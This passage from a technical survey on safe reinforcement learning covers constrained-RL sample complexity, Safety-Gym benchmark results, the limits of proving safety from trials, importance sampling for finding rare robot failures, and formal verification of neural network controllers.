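| Finite, episodes only (Liu, Li and Yang) | SAH³/ε² episodes | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes |
| Finite, generative model (Liu, Yang and Vaswani) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Finite, m limits, generative model (Buckley and colleagues) | mSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | m³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Linear, generative model (Liu, Yang and Vaswani) | p²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | p²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) |

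Relaxed feasibility takes about as much data as solving the same problem with no constraint. In the first row, strict feasibility multiplies the number of episodes by H²/ζ², which is about 4,400 for H = 1,000 and ζ = 15. Wei and colleagues proved for long-run average costs that no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/ζ² in the worst case. The algorithms for strict feasibility also take ζ, or a lower bound on it, as an input, so the user has to know in advance how safe the safest policy is.

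### When the network cannot represent the costs

The sample complexities in the table assume that the learner can represent the costs exactly, either in a lookup table or as a weighted sum of known features. Real networks satisfy neither assumption. Liu, Li and Yang leave function approximation to later work, and very little is known about strict feasibility with it.

The theorem about the tighter limit applies more widely, to any solver and any method of estimating costs, provided we can bound their error f. When a network cannot represent the true values, part of f is a systematic error that more data will not remove. In the example with ζ = 15, a systematic error of 3 exceeds the permitted 2.5, so the guarantee fails however long training lasts.

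Some of this error is avoidable because the limit concerns only the average cost from the starting states, which an engineer can estimate without a value network by running the policy many times and averaging the total costs. But training still requires working out which actions in which states caused the cost, and deep methods usually use a learned cost critic for this. There is no useful general bound on f for such critics, and the reward critics that Lin and colleagues measured on humanoids were wrong by several hundred percent.

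The critic's errors are also likely to be underestimates of cost, which are the dangerous kind, because training a policy to keep estimated cost low moves it towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Reward maximisation favours overestimated values for the same reason. Using the higher of two cost estimates, as TD3 uses the lower of two value estimates, could reduce this bias.

### What deep methods achieve on benchmarks

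Most evidence about constrained deep reinforcement learning comes from Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, from 2023. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes boxes among hazards. In the velocity tasks, a walking or swimming robot incurs a cost for each time step above a speed limit. The usual cost limit is 25 per episode, so if each of these time steps costs 1, the robot can exceed the speed limit on 25 of them per episode and still count as safe.

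Belouadah and colleagues trained 12 methods on nine of these tasks for ten million steps, with five runs each. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses PPO in the second step of the Lagrangian method, ended with a cost above the limit on four tasks, though by less than 2 on three of them. The table shows final costs for the navigation tasks. C-TRPO is a recent variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region so that, in theory, it contains only policies within the limit.

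| Task (limit 25) | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 22.0 | 26.9 | 24.8 | 23.7 |
| Point Button | 24.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 24.4 |
| Car Goal | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| Car Button | 25.8 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 23.4 |

CPO and C-TRPO, which are designed to stay within the limit at every update, did worse here than the plain Lagrangian method. CSPO's cost stayed below 25 on all nine tasks. But these figures are interquartile means, so they leave out the highest quarter of the costs.

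Longer training seems to help. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster benchmark, partly from harder versions of Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They trained each method for 500 million steps, with ten runs, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian finished within the limit in 23 of the 24 cases, but it had the highest reward of the safe methods in only two. P3O, which gradually raises a cost penalty up to a cap, had the highest reward in eight cases and was safe in about 17. The PPO version of Saute RL, which has the strictest aim of the methods tested, was safe in only six, and PPO with no constraint was safe in three.

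A method can exceed its cost limit during training and still finish within it. On a humanoid speed task, three of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked did so, and the fourth also finished within the limit. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself, so its cost was often more than twice the limit. The PID version of the Lagrangian method violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian wherever either violated it. *SteinGate* (2026), which introduces a method aimed at tail risk, reports that Lagrangian methods stayed above the limit for long periods on Safety-Gymnasium, and that CPO's cost remained close to the limit or above it. These violations are harmless when a policy learns in simulation, but each one could be an accident when it learns on a physical robot.

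Results from a small number of training runs can also mislead. Tomilin and colleagues found that, on two of their tasks, the confidence interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three had similar results by chance.

Lowering the limit does not always make a policy safer. PPO-Lagrangian adapted well to limits of 15, 25 and 35 in Tomilin and colleagues' tests, though its reward fell as the limit tightened. But in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), lowering the limit from 25 to 2 made both reward and safety worse within five million steps. This fits the theory, in which a tighter limit helps only while enough margin remains, but poor tuning or short training could also explain it.

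Wagner and colleagues set the cost limit to zero and counted the episodes without any violations, which is a much better measure for crashes than average cost. They trained 11 methods for 20 million steps, with five runs each, on the hardest level of several navigation tasks and on two velocity tasks. The table shows their results for two of the navigation tasks.

| Method | Point Goal, episodes with no violation | Point Goal, average reward | Car Goal, episodes with no violation | Car Goal, average reward |
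|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 | 45% | 2.6 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 82% | −0.9 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 | 89% | −2.1 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 66% | 2.1 |

No method avoided violations in more than 89 percent of episodes on either task. CPO and C-TRPO came closest to avoiding violations altogether, but their negative rewards mean the robots mostly moved away from their goals. SB-TRPO did the task but violated the constraint in about a third of episodes. On an easier task, where a one-legged hopper had to stay under a speed limit, several methods, including CPO and SB-TRPO, had almost no violations.

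These episodes came from the end of training, when the policies were still adding random noise to their actions, so they might do better without it. But Wagner and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, which affect all the methods. They recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate while the robot runs.

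## What trials alone can establish about safety

Even if a policy had never failed in Wagner and colleagues' tests, that would not have shown it was safe, because without further assumptions no number of trials can rule out a later failure.

### Why samples cannot establish "never"

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked when a learner can find a policy that nearly maximises the probability of satisfying a statement in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express both "always" and "eventually" properties. They looked for a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses ε and δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's probability of satisfying the statement must be within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the statement, and the numbers of states and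 actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them.

There is a proof that this guarantee is possible only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the statement. "No collision in the first 500 steps" meets this condition, but "no collision ever" does not, because a run that has been safe so far can still fail at the next step.

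Two small MDPs are enough to show the idea of the proof. Each has a starting state, a safe state and an unsafe state, and the machine can never leave the safe or unsafe state once it gets there. In the first MDP, action 1 moves the machine from the start to the safe state with probability p, and action 2 moves it to the unsafe state with probability p. Otherwise the machine stays at the start. The second MDP swaps the two actions. A policy that always chooses action 1 therefore never reaches the unsafe state in the first MDP, but eventually reaches it with probability 1 in the second. For any policy, the probabilities of staying safe in the two MDPs add up to 1, so no policy can be close to the best in both.

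Until the machine leaves the starting state, the two MDPs produce identical data. The chance of seeing it leave within N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 100,000, this is about 9.5 percent. Otherwise the learner can only guess which MDP it is in, so in at least one of the two its chance of finding a good policy is at most about 55 percent.

A learner needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples to succeed with probability 1 − δ in both MDPs. For δ = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁶, that is about 1.6 million samples. But p is unknown, and any number of samples is too few if p is small enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin also ran several published algorithms for LTL objectives on an example of this kind. As they reduced p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

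This limit is separate from the difficulties of continuous control. The example has three states and two actions, so a table can store every value exactly. The limit also applies to a learner with a generative model.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for the whole class of safety specifications. Yang, Littman and Carbin's theorem is stronger because it covers each individual formula that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. Alur and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of robustness. With discounted rewards, a policy that is optimal for slightly wrong transition probabilities is still nearly optimal for the true ones. With safety specifications, a policy that looks perfectly safe under the estimated probabilities can be certain to fail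 under the true ones, however small the error in the estimates.

In a proof by Alur and colleagues, a machine can stay where it is or move permanently to a second place. One place is safe forever, and the other has a small chance of failure at every step. For any given amount of data, that chance can be so small that the data will probably look the same for both places. They also considered translating safety into a discounted reward, which learners can handle. They proved that, for a broad class of translations, a near-optimal policy for the reward can still be far from optimal for safety.

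The same reasoning applies to testing a finished policy. If a controller always chooses action 1 and has not failed so far, its record is equally consistent with it never failing and with it being certain to fail later.

### Assumptions that avoid the limit

The simplest remedy is a finite horizon. If an action causes a failure with probability p at each step, the probability that it causes one within H steps is at most Hp. For H = 500 and p = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 0.0005. A danger rare enough for the learner to miss is then unlikely to cause a failure within the horizon, so the learner can succeed without knowing p.

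Discounting works for a similar reason. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that PAC guarantees are possible for any uniformly continuous objective. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for failure, a failure after about 460 steps lowers the discounted total by less than 0.01. But discounting changes the meaning of safety. In the two MDPs with p = 10⁻⁶, the action that eventually leads to certain failure has an expected discounted penalty of only about 0.0001, so it looks almost as good as the safe one.

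A guarantee for all future time is possible if the engineer knows a lower bound on every positive transition probability. If that bound is 0.01, for example, any possible transition shows up within 300 tries at least about 95 percent of the time, so not seeing it is evidence that it cannot happen. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a more general quantity, the recurrence time T. By time T, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has settled into a set of states that it will never leave and has visited each of them twice. The paper's algorithm builds a model from sampled runs of length T and assumes that actions it has not sampled enough lead to success, so it keeps trying them. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially with T and the size of the problem.

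T is usually unknown, but if S is the number of states and p_min the smallest positive transition probability, Perez and colleagues prove that

T ≤ 2S · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^S).

For p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 22,000 steps with three states and more than 700 billion with ten. The true T can be far smaller, but the engineer would need another way to know it. The bound does not apply to a robot with continuous random disturbances, because each exact next state has probability zero, so there is no smallest positive probability.

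Knowledge of the dynamics can replace trials altogether. If the cart's brakes always deliver at least 1 m/s², the algebra for x ≥ v²/2 proves safety for all future time. Calibrated models of the dynamics are a weaker form of this knowledge, and learning methods can use them to stay safe during training.

### How many clean trials are enough

With a fixed horizon, trials can support a guarantee, and the question is how many trials it takes. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability f. The chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − f)^N. If f is so large that this chance is below 5 percent, a clean record would be a surprise, so we can reject that value of f with 95 percent confidence. The largest f that we cannot reject satisfies (1 − f)^N = 0.05, which gives

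f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Fifty clean trials therefore support a limit of about 6 percent, and 1,000 support 0.3 percent. A single failure in N trials raises the limit to about 4.7/N.

Cars and aircraft need much lower failure rates. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles driven without one. Its cars must therefore cause less than one accident per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate of road deaths in the United States. Driving 100 million miles without causing an accident gives only 63 percent confidence that the cars meet this limit, and 95 percent confidence takes 300 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 30 miles per hour, day and night, would need more than 11 years to drive that far.

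For large airliners, American and European regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Showing this with failure-free flights alone would take 3 billion hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Manufacturers instead combine test results for separate components with an analysis of how the components can fail together. This is hard for a neural network, which has no separate parts with their own failure rates.

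The 3/N rule also requires that the policy stay the same during the trials, so the count has to start again after any further training. Picking the best of several policies also weakens the evidence. Suppose an engineer trains 50 policies that each fail in 1 percent of trials, tests each one 300 times, and deploys one with a clean record. There is about a 92 percent chance that at least one has a clean record by luck. A limit on the failure rate that holds for all 50 policies at once is about 6.9/N instead of 3/N.

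The limit applies only to trials of the tested length. After 1,000 clean runs of ten seconds, the failure rate could still be 0.3 percent per run. At that rate, if each later ten-second period carries the same independent risk, an hour of operation has a 66 percent chance of failure. If the motors overheat after half an hour, the short runs provide no evidence about that risk.

### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

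Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed that random testing can easily miss a learned controller's failures. They trained a simulated humanoid with 21 joints to stand, using just under 300,000 episodes. Each test began from a random standing pose, and a fall counted as a failure. The median of five trained controllers fell about once in 110,000 random tests. Testing that controller long enough to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one fall would therefore take more episodes than training it did.

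Uesato and colleagues used a learned failure predictor to choose the starting poses, and then needed only about 33 tests to find a fall. The predictor is a network f(x) that estimates the probability of failure from starting condition x. They trained it on data from the controller's own training, when falls were much more common, because 300,000 random tests of the finished controller would produce only about three falls to learn from. The network also received the stage of training as an input, so that it could account for the controller's progress.

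In each round, the search draws many new random poses and runs the controller from the one with the highest predicted risk of a fall, repeating this until the controller falls. Drawing new poses keeps the search from returning to one that the predictor has misjudged. The predictor can greatly overestimate the chance of a fall and still be useful, because the search only uses its ranking of the poses. This works if the poses that were difficult for early versions of the controller are still the most difficult for the final one.

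A simpler method is to repeat the starting poses that led to falls during training. It needed a median of about 10,000 tests to find a fall, but for one of the five controllers it found none, and the team had to return to random testing. A controller can learn to handle the poses it has practised and still fall from others.

Finding one fall proves that falls are possible but does not show how likely they are. To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which tests risky conditions more often than they normally occur and then corrects for this. Let P(x) be the normal probability of starting condition x and Q(x) its probability in the tests. If Cᵢ is 1 when test i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n tests is

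(1/n) Σᵢ Cᵢ · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Suppose 1 percent of starting poses are hard, the humanoid falls from 1 percent of these, and it never falls from the others. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 random tests would produce about one fall. If half the tests use hard poses, they produce about 50 falls. Each fall then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a fall, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/10,000, or 1 in 10,000. This estimate has much less random error than the one from random tests.

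The estimate is most precise when Q is proportional to P times the square root of the true failure probability. Uesato and colleagues approximated this by drawing a random pose, testing it with probability √f(x), and otherwise discarding it. Discarding a pose takes almost no time, because the predictor is much faster than the simulator. The table shows their results for the humanoid and for a simulated racing car that had to avoid hitting walls.

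| | Humanoid | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Tests to find a failure, random | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Tests to find a failure, with predictor | 33 | 5 |
| Tests to estimate the failure rate, random | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| Tests to estimate the failure rate, with predictor | 15,000 | 750 |

The first two rows are medians over five controllers. The last two give the number of tests needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time. The predictor speeds up estimation much less than search, because a search can stop after finding one kind of failure, but an estimate has to include every kind.

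### When the predictor overlooks a kind of failure

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average as long as the predictor leaves every failure some chance of appearing in the tests, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose that in the earlier example one pose in 10,000 always causes a fall, but the predictor gives it a risk near zero, so it makes up only one test in a million. The true failure rate is now 2 in 10,000. In 10,000 tests, there is a 99 percent chance that this pose never appears, in which case the estimate is about half the true rate. If the pose appears once, that fall counts as 100 falls and the estimate is about 50 times too high.

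Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. It gets worse when randomness enters at every step, because the correction is then a product with one factor per step. If each factor is 1.1, the correction for a run of 100 steps is almost 14,000. They study language models, which sample each word at random, but a robot with random disturbances at every step has the same problem.

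Their method adjusts the model's weights to make a rare output common, and it limits the adjustment when the correction factors become too uneven. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they had independent estimates of the true probability. For the simplest kind of event, the appearance of particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling at probabilities below 10⁻⁷. Even so, with 128 samples per estimate, 5 percent of the estimates for such rare events were off by more than a factor of about 16.

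Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper limit on the failure rate that holds even when the predictor is poor. They draw a fraction α of the tests from the region where they expect failures and the rest from the normal distribution. No correction factor can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β, the failure rate is at most

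Z + √(2V log(2/β)/N) + 7W log(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z is the importance-sampling estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes.

In one test, a simulated car had to avoid hitting the car in front. Dietrich and colleagues calculated the safe starting conditions for braking at 8 m/s², but the car braked at only 3 m/s². It crashed from about 0.85 percent of these conditions, nearly all close to the edge of the supposedly safe set. The new limit approached the true failure rate much faster than the limit from random tests. After a million tests of a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the new limit was 0.0138 and the limit from random tests was 0.0143, while the true rate was about 0.0137.

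These failure rates are near or above 1 percent, and the advantage disappears for very rare failures. If no test fails, Z and V are zero and only the last term remains. With α = 0.15 and 95 percent confidence, that term is about 10/N, which is worse than the 3/N from random testing. A better inequality could reduce the 10, but ruling out failures in a region the predictor overlooks would still take at least as many tests as random testing, because only the 85 percent of tests from the normal distribution can reach that region. Importance sampling can estimate a rate of one in a billion with few tests, but relying on that estimate requires trusting the predictor to cover every important kind of failure.

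### Rare failures on recent robots

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also uses predicted risk to decide what a robot should practise. The researchers began with a policy for a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 that failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 runs, or about once in 2,800. They trained a network to predict failures, used it to choose difficult terrain, and trained a second policy on the results. During operation, the network switches to the second policy when the predicted risk is high. After six rounds, the failure rate was 1.47 in 10,000. Extra training on randomly chosen terrain barely reduced the rate, although the two procedures also used different training settings.

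The improvement makes further testing harder, since a failure now occurs only about once in 6,800 runs. The last part of the reduction, from 2.43 to 1.47 failures in 10,000 runs, came from lowering the risk level at which the second policy takes over. The robot's safety therefore depends partly on a predictor whose output He and colleagues describe as a ranking of risks, not a calibrated probability.

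He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to pick up and place a banana. Their estimate of its failure rate fell from 11.15 to 3.72 percent, based on 50 weighted trials. Because the weights were uneven, the estimate was only about as precise as one from 12 ordinary trials (an effective sample size of 12.44). Even 12 trials without a failure would support an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than 22 percent. They warn that their results do not certify safety in uncontrolled places or around people.

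When only a few trials are practical, even finding the main kinds of failure is difficult. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a search with only 30 trials of a four-legged robot, ten random and 20 chosen by a learned model. The search deliberately covered failures of different severity and found two symmetric kinds of failure, related to sideways speed and turning rate. In an experiment with two random seeds, the resulting model had an average accuracy of 0.80 on held-out failures, compared with 0.70 for an earlier method. This is useful for debugging, but a model with this error rate cannot show that no other kinds of failure exist.

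### When deployment differs from the tests

These limits all apply to the distribution of conditions in the tests. Khor and Weng point out in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) that the same policy visits different states in a simulator and in the real world, because the dynamics differ. They argue that more realistic simulators, randomised simulators and deliberately difficult tests can make a policy more robust, but that none guarantees good performance under particular real conditions.

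Their remedy is to calculate the worst average performance over all distributions close to the simulated one. If q(s) is the probability of state s in the simulator and ρ(s) its probability elsewhere, they require

Σ ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k.

For k = 0.01, the probability of a typical state may change by about 10 percent. If the failure probability in the tests is f, the constraint allows it to rise to f + √(k f(1 − f)). A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could then become 11 in 10,000, because the whole change can fall on the few states where the policy fails. A million clean trials support a limit of 3 in a million on the failure probability under test conditions. With k = 0.01, the limit for deployment rises to about 176 in a million, which is no tighter than 17,000 clean trials under the exact deployment conditions would support.

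Khor and Weng report that their worst-case estimate predicted the real performance of walking policies better than the simulator's average did. They also give a proof that the estimate ranks policies at least as reliably as the average does, but one step assumes that using the worst case instead of the average reduces the variance of the performance measure. The variance increases for rare failures, so the proof does not cover them.

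The method also needs a value for k, which nobody can measure before deployment. It accounts only for changes in how often tested conditions occur. If q(s) is zero, the constraint forces ρ(s) to be zero, so the worst case excludes any condition that was absent from the tests.

A cart that travels at 2 m/s and always starts full braking 2 metres from the wall can pass any number of tests on a dry floor. If a wet floor reduces its braking to 0.8 m/s², it hits the wall every time, at about 0.9 m/s.

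## Verifying a trained neural network policy

Each test run covers a single starting condition, so testing always leaves some conditions unchecked. Formal verification instead calculates what a policy can do for every input in a region at once. It treats the trained network as a fixed formula with known weights, so it applies however far the policy's return is from optimal. It can prove that a mediocre policy is safe, or that the optimal policy for a badly chosen reward is unsafe.

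*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) applies this to controllers that are approximate by design. Ten times a second, such a controller searches by gradient descent for the best sequence of future actions, but it stops after five or eight steps and uses the sequence it has found. The paper treats each gradient step as part of the system's dynamics and calculates bounds on all the states that could follow, which doesn't require knowing the true optimum.

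### One decision or a whole run

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) distinguishes open-loop verification, which checks only a network's outputs, from closed-loop verification, which checks the network together with the machine it controls. Open-loop verification determines whether any input in a given region leads to an output in a given unsafe set. If the policy chooses among a few discrete actions, an unsafe output might be one that scores "forward" highest when there is an obstacle ahead. With continuous actions, the unsafe set is a range of forces or torques.

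Suppose a policy for the cart reads only the distance x to the wall. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = max(0, 3 − x) and h₂ = max(0, 2 − x),

and commands braking of b = h₁ − h₂. (Engineers call the function max(0, z) a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.) The policy starts to brake 3 metres from the wall and brakes at the full 1 m/s² from 2 metres onwards. An open-loop check might ask whether it ever commands negative braking, which would speed the cart up, at any distance between 1 and 4 metres. It never does, because b always lies between 0 and 1.

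This does not show that the cart stops in time. A cart that reaches the 3-metre mark at 2 m/s stops half a metre from the wall, but one that reaches it at 3 m/s hits the wall at 2 m/s, even though every decision along the way passes the check.

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked single decisions of navigation policies with continuous actions. At each state they evaluated, they computed bounds on all the actions the policy could choose under limited sensor noise, and tested whether these actions kept the robot within set safety margins. A TD3 policy trained without any cost constraint passed at 98.4 percent of states but collided in 15 percent of runs, while a policy trained with a Lagrangian method passed at 97.4 percent of states and collided in 4 percent of runs. They also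 found that rankings by average cost and by verification can differ, and concluded that verification captures risks that average cost misses. The TD3 policy's collision rate suggests that checking single decisions also misses some risks.

### Bounding the output of a small network

The simplest way to verify the cart's policy is to pass ranges instead of numbers through the network. For x between 1 and 4, 3 − x lies between −1 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. In the same way, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. So h₁ − h₂ lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

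These bounds are correct but loose, because the calculation lets h₁ and h₂ vary independently even though both depend on the same x. Reaching −1 would require h₁ to be 0, which needs a distance of at least 3 metres, and h₂ to be 1 at the same time, which needs a distance of 1 metre.

Bounds can relate to the unsafe set in three ways:

- If they do not overlap the unsafe set, no input in the region gives an unsafe output, which proves safety.
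- If they lie entirely inside the unsafe set, every input in the region gives an unsafe output, which proves a violation.
- If they overlap it only partly, they decide nothing, because the network may never produce the outputs in the overlap.

Here the unsafe set is b < 0 and the bounds are −1 and 2, so the result is inconclusive. Suppose instead that the policy had to brake at 0.9 m/s² or more between 2.2 and 2.6 metres from the wall. The bounds on b there are 0.4 and 0.8, so the policy provably breaks this rule at every distance in the range. A single bad input also proves a violation, so many tools search for one. Manganaris and colleagues call this search falsification.

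Better methods keep track of x by bounding each neuron with straight lines. Between 1 and 4 metres, h₂ never rises above the line (4 − x)/3, which joins its values at the two ends. From below, h₁ never drops under the line k(3 − x), for any slope k between 0 and 1. Subtracting the first line from the second gives a lower bound on b. With k = 0 or k = 1, its smallest value is still −1, but with k = 1/3 the terms in x cancel:

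b ≥ (3 − x)/3 − (4 − x)/3 = −1/3.

Linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis (LiRPA) is a form of bound propagation that uses linear bounds. It carries the bounds through a deep network layer by layer and uses gradient descent to choose slopes that tighten them. The method runs quickly on graphics processors. The bounds are valid for any permitted slopes, so a poor choice of slopes only makes them looser.

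### Branch and bound

The lower bound of −1/3 is still inconclusive. Branch and bound splits the problem and bounds each part separately. Here we split the range at 2 metres, where h₂ switches off. From 1 to 2 metres, both neurons are active and b = (3 − x) − (2 − x) = 1. From 2 to 4 metres, h₂ is zero, so b equals h₁, which cannot be negative. The two parts cover the whole range, so this proves that braking is never negative.

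In general, the algorithm keeps a list of unresolved parts. It computes bounds for one part and removes it if the bounds prove it safe. If the algorithm finds a real counterexample, it stops. Otherwise, it splits the part in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by fixing whether a ReLU neuron is on or off. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear in that part, and a standard solver can determine exactly whether the part is safe.

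Exact verification is difficult because there can be so many parts to check. If n neurons can be either on or off within the region, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about a trillion for 40 neurons. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. A network can encode any Boolean formula, so that finding an input with a given output amounts to finding values that make the formula true. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. This is a worst-case result, and practical queries are often much easier, because most neurons stay on or stay off over a small region and good bounds settle many parts without further splitting.

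### Adding the dynamics

Closed-loop verification starts with a set of initial states, bounds the actions that the policy can choose there, and uses a model of the machine to find a set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the calculation from that new set, and so on for every time step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the machine is safe for the whole period. An overlap may be due only to loose bounds.

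Small overestimates can grow quickly because each step starts from the range computed at the previous step. In the linear quadratic regulator from earlier, the next state is s + a and the best action is a = −0.618s. If s starts between −1 and 1, the true range shrinks to 38.2 percent of its width at every step. A verifier that bounds the action separately, between −0.618 and 0.618, and adds the two ranges gets a next state between −1.618 and 1.618. After ten steps the computed range reaches 123 in each direction, while the true state is within 0.0001 of zero, so the bounds fail to show that the controller is stable.

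Linear bounds avoid this error because they describe the action as a function of the state. Another error comes from the shape of the sets. If a verifier stores each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the dynamics turn the set by 45 degrees per step, each new box has to be √2 times wider than the last to contain the turned box. After ten steps it is 32 times too wide. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. More flexible shapes reduce it but take more computation.

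A verifier can also treat several steps, or the whole run, as a single large network, which preserves how later states depend on the first one. This gives tighter bounds but takes more computation, since a controller with 192 neurons becomes a network with 9,600 over 50 steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a tool called CLIPPER that normally works step by step and switches to the longer calculation when a check fails. It can also split the set of states in the middle of a run instead of only at the start. With the same number of splits, this reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 on two tasks.

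Even so, the starting sets may have to be tiny. Le and colleagues calculated five seconds of motion for a simplified quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane, with starting positions that filled a square 0.02 millimetres wide. The calculation took 71 minutes. The calculation for a cart balancing a pole took about five and a half hours, with starting positions that varied by only 0.1 millimetres.

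### What tools have verified

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares tools on open-loop problems. One group of methods maps all the inputs for which a policy gives an unsafe output, which is more useful for repairing the policy than a yes-or-no answer about whether it is safe. The table shows the results for VCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

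| Method | Share of unsafe inputs found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

The approximate methods are hundreds to thousands of times faster, but they miss almost a tenth of the unsafe inputs. That may be good enough to decide where a policy needs more training, but an input outside the region they mark as unsafe is not necessarily safe. All the policies in the survey's comparisons, including those for a lunar lander and a cart with a pole, choose among discrete actions, so the results provide little evidence about policies that output continuous values such as motor torques.

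Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks. The closest equivalent is a category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, that tests neural network controllers in closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table gives the time three of the tools took to prove the required property. A dash means the tool produced no proof.

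| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | – |
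| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | – | – | – |

These five have continuous actions. VCAS is also one of the 12 benchmarks, but its actions are nine discrete advisories. For each version they were run on, the tools took under half a second to either prove that the aircraft stay apart or find a near collision, depending on the initial climb rate.

The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the systems have at most 12 state variables. Sasaki and colleagues name reinforcement learning as the training method for only two of the tasks, navigation and docking. Many of the other networks learned to imitate a conventional controller, which may make them smoother and easier to verify.

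CORA took about 1/180 as long to verify the navigation policy when the learner had updated it on whole sets of nearby states (the robust version) instead of single points. How easily a policy can be verified seems to depend less on how close it is to optimal than on how gradually its output changes with its input.

A proof also depends on how the verifier models time. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modeled the command as changing continuously and found a run in which the same controller misses the target. None of six tools produced a proof for the time-stepped version of the quadrotor task that Akinwande and colleagues used, although CORA had proved the continuous-time version in 33 seconds.

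### Probabilistic bounds

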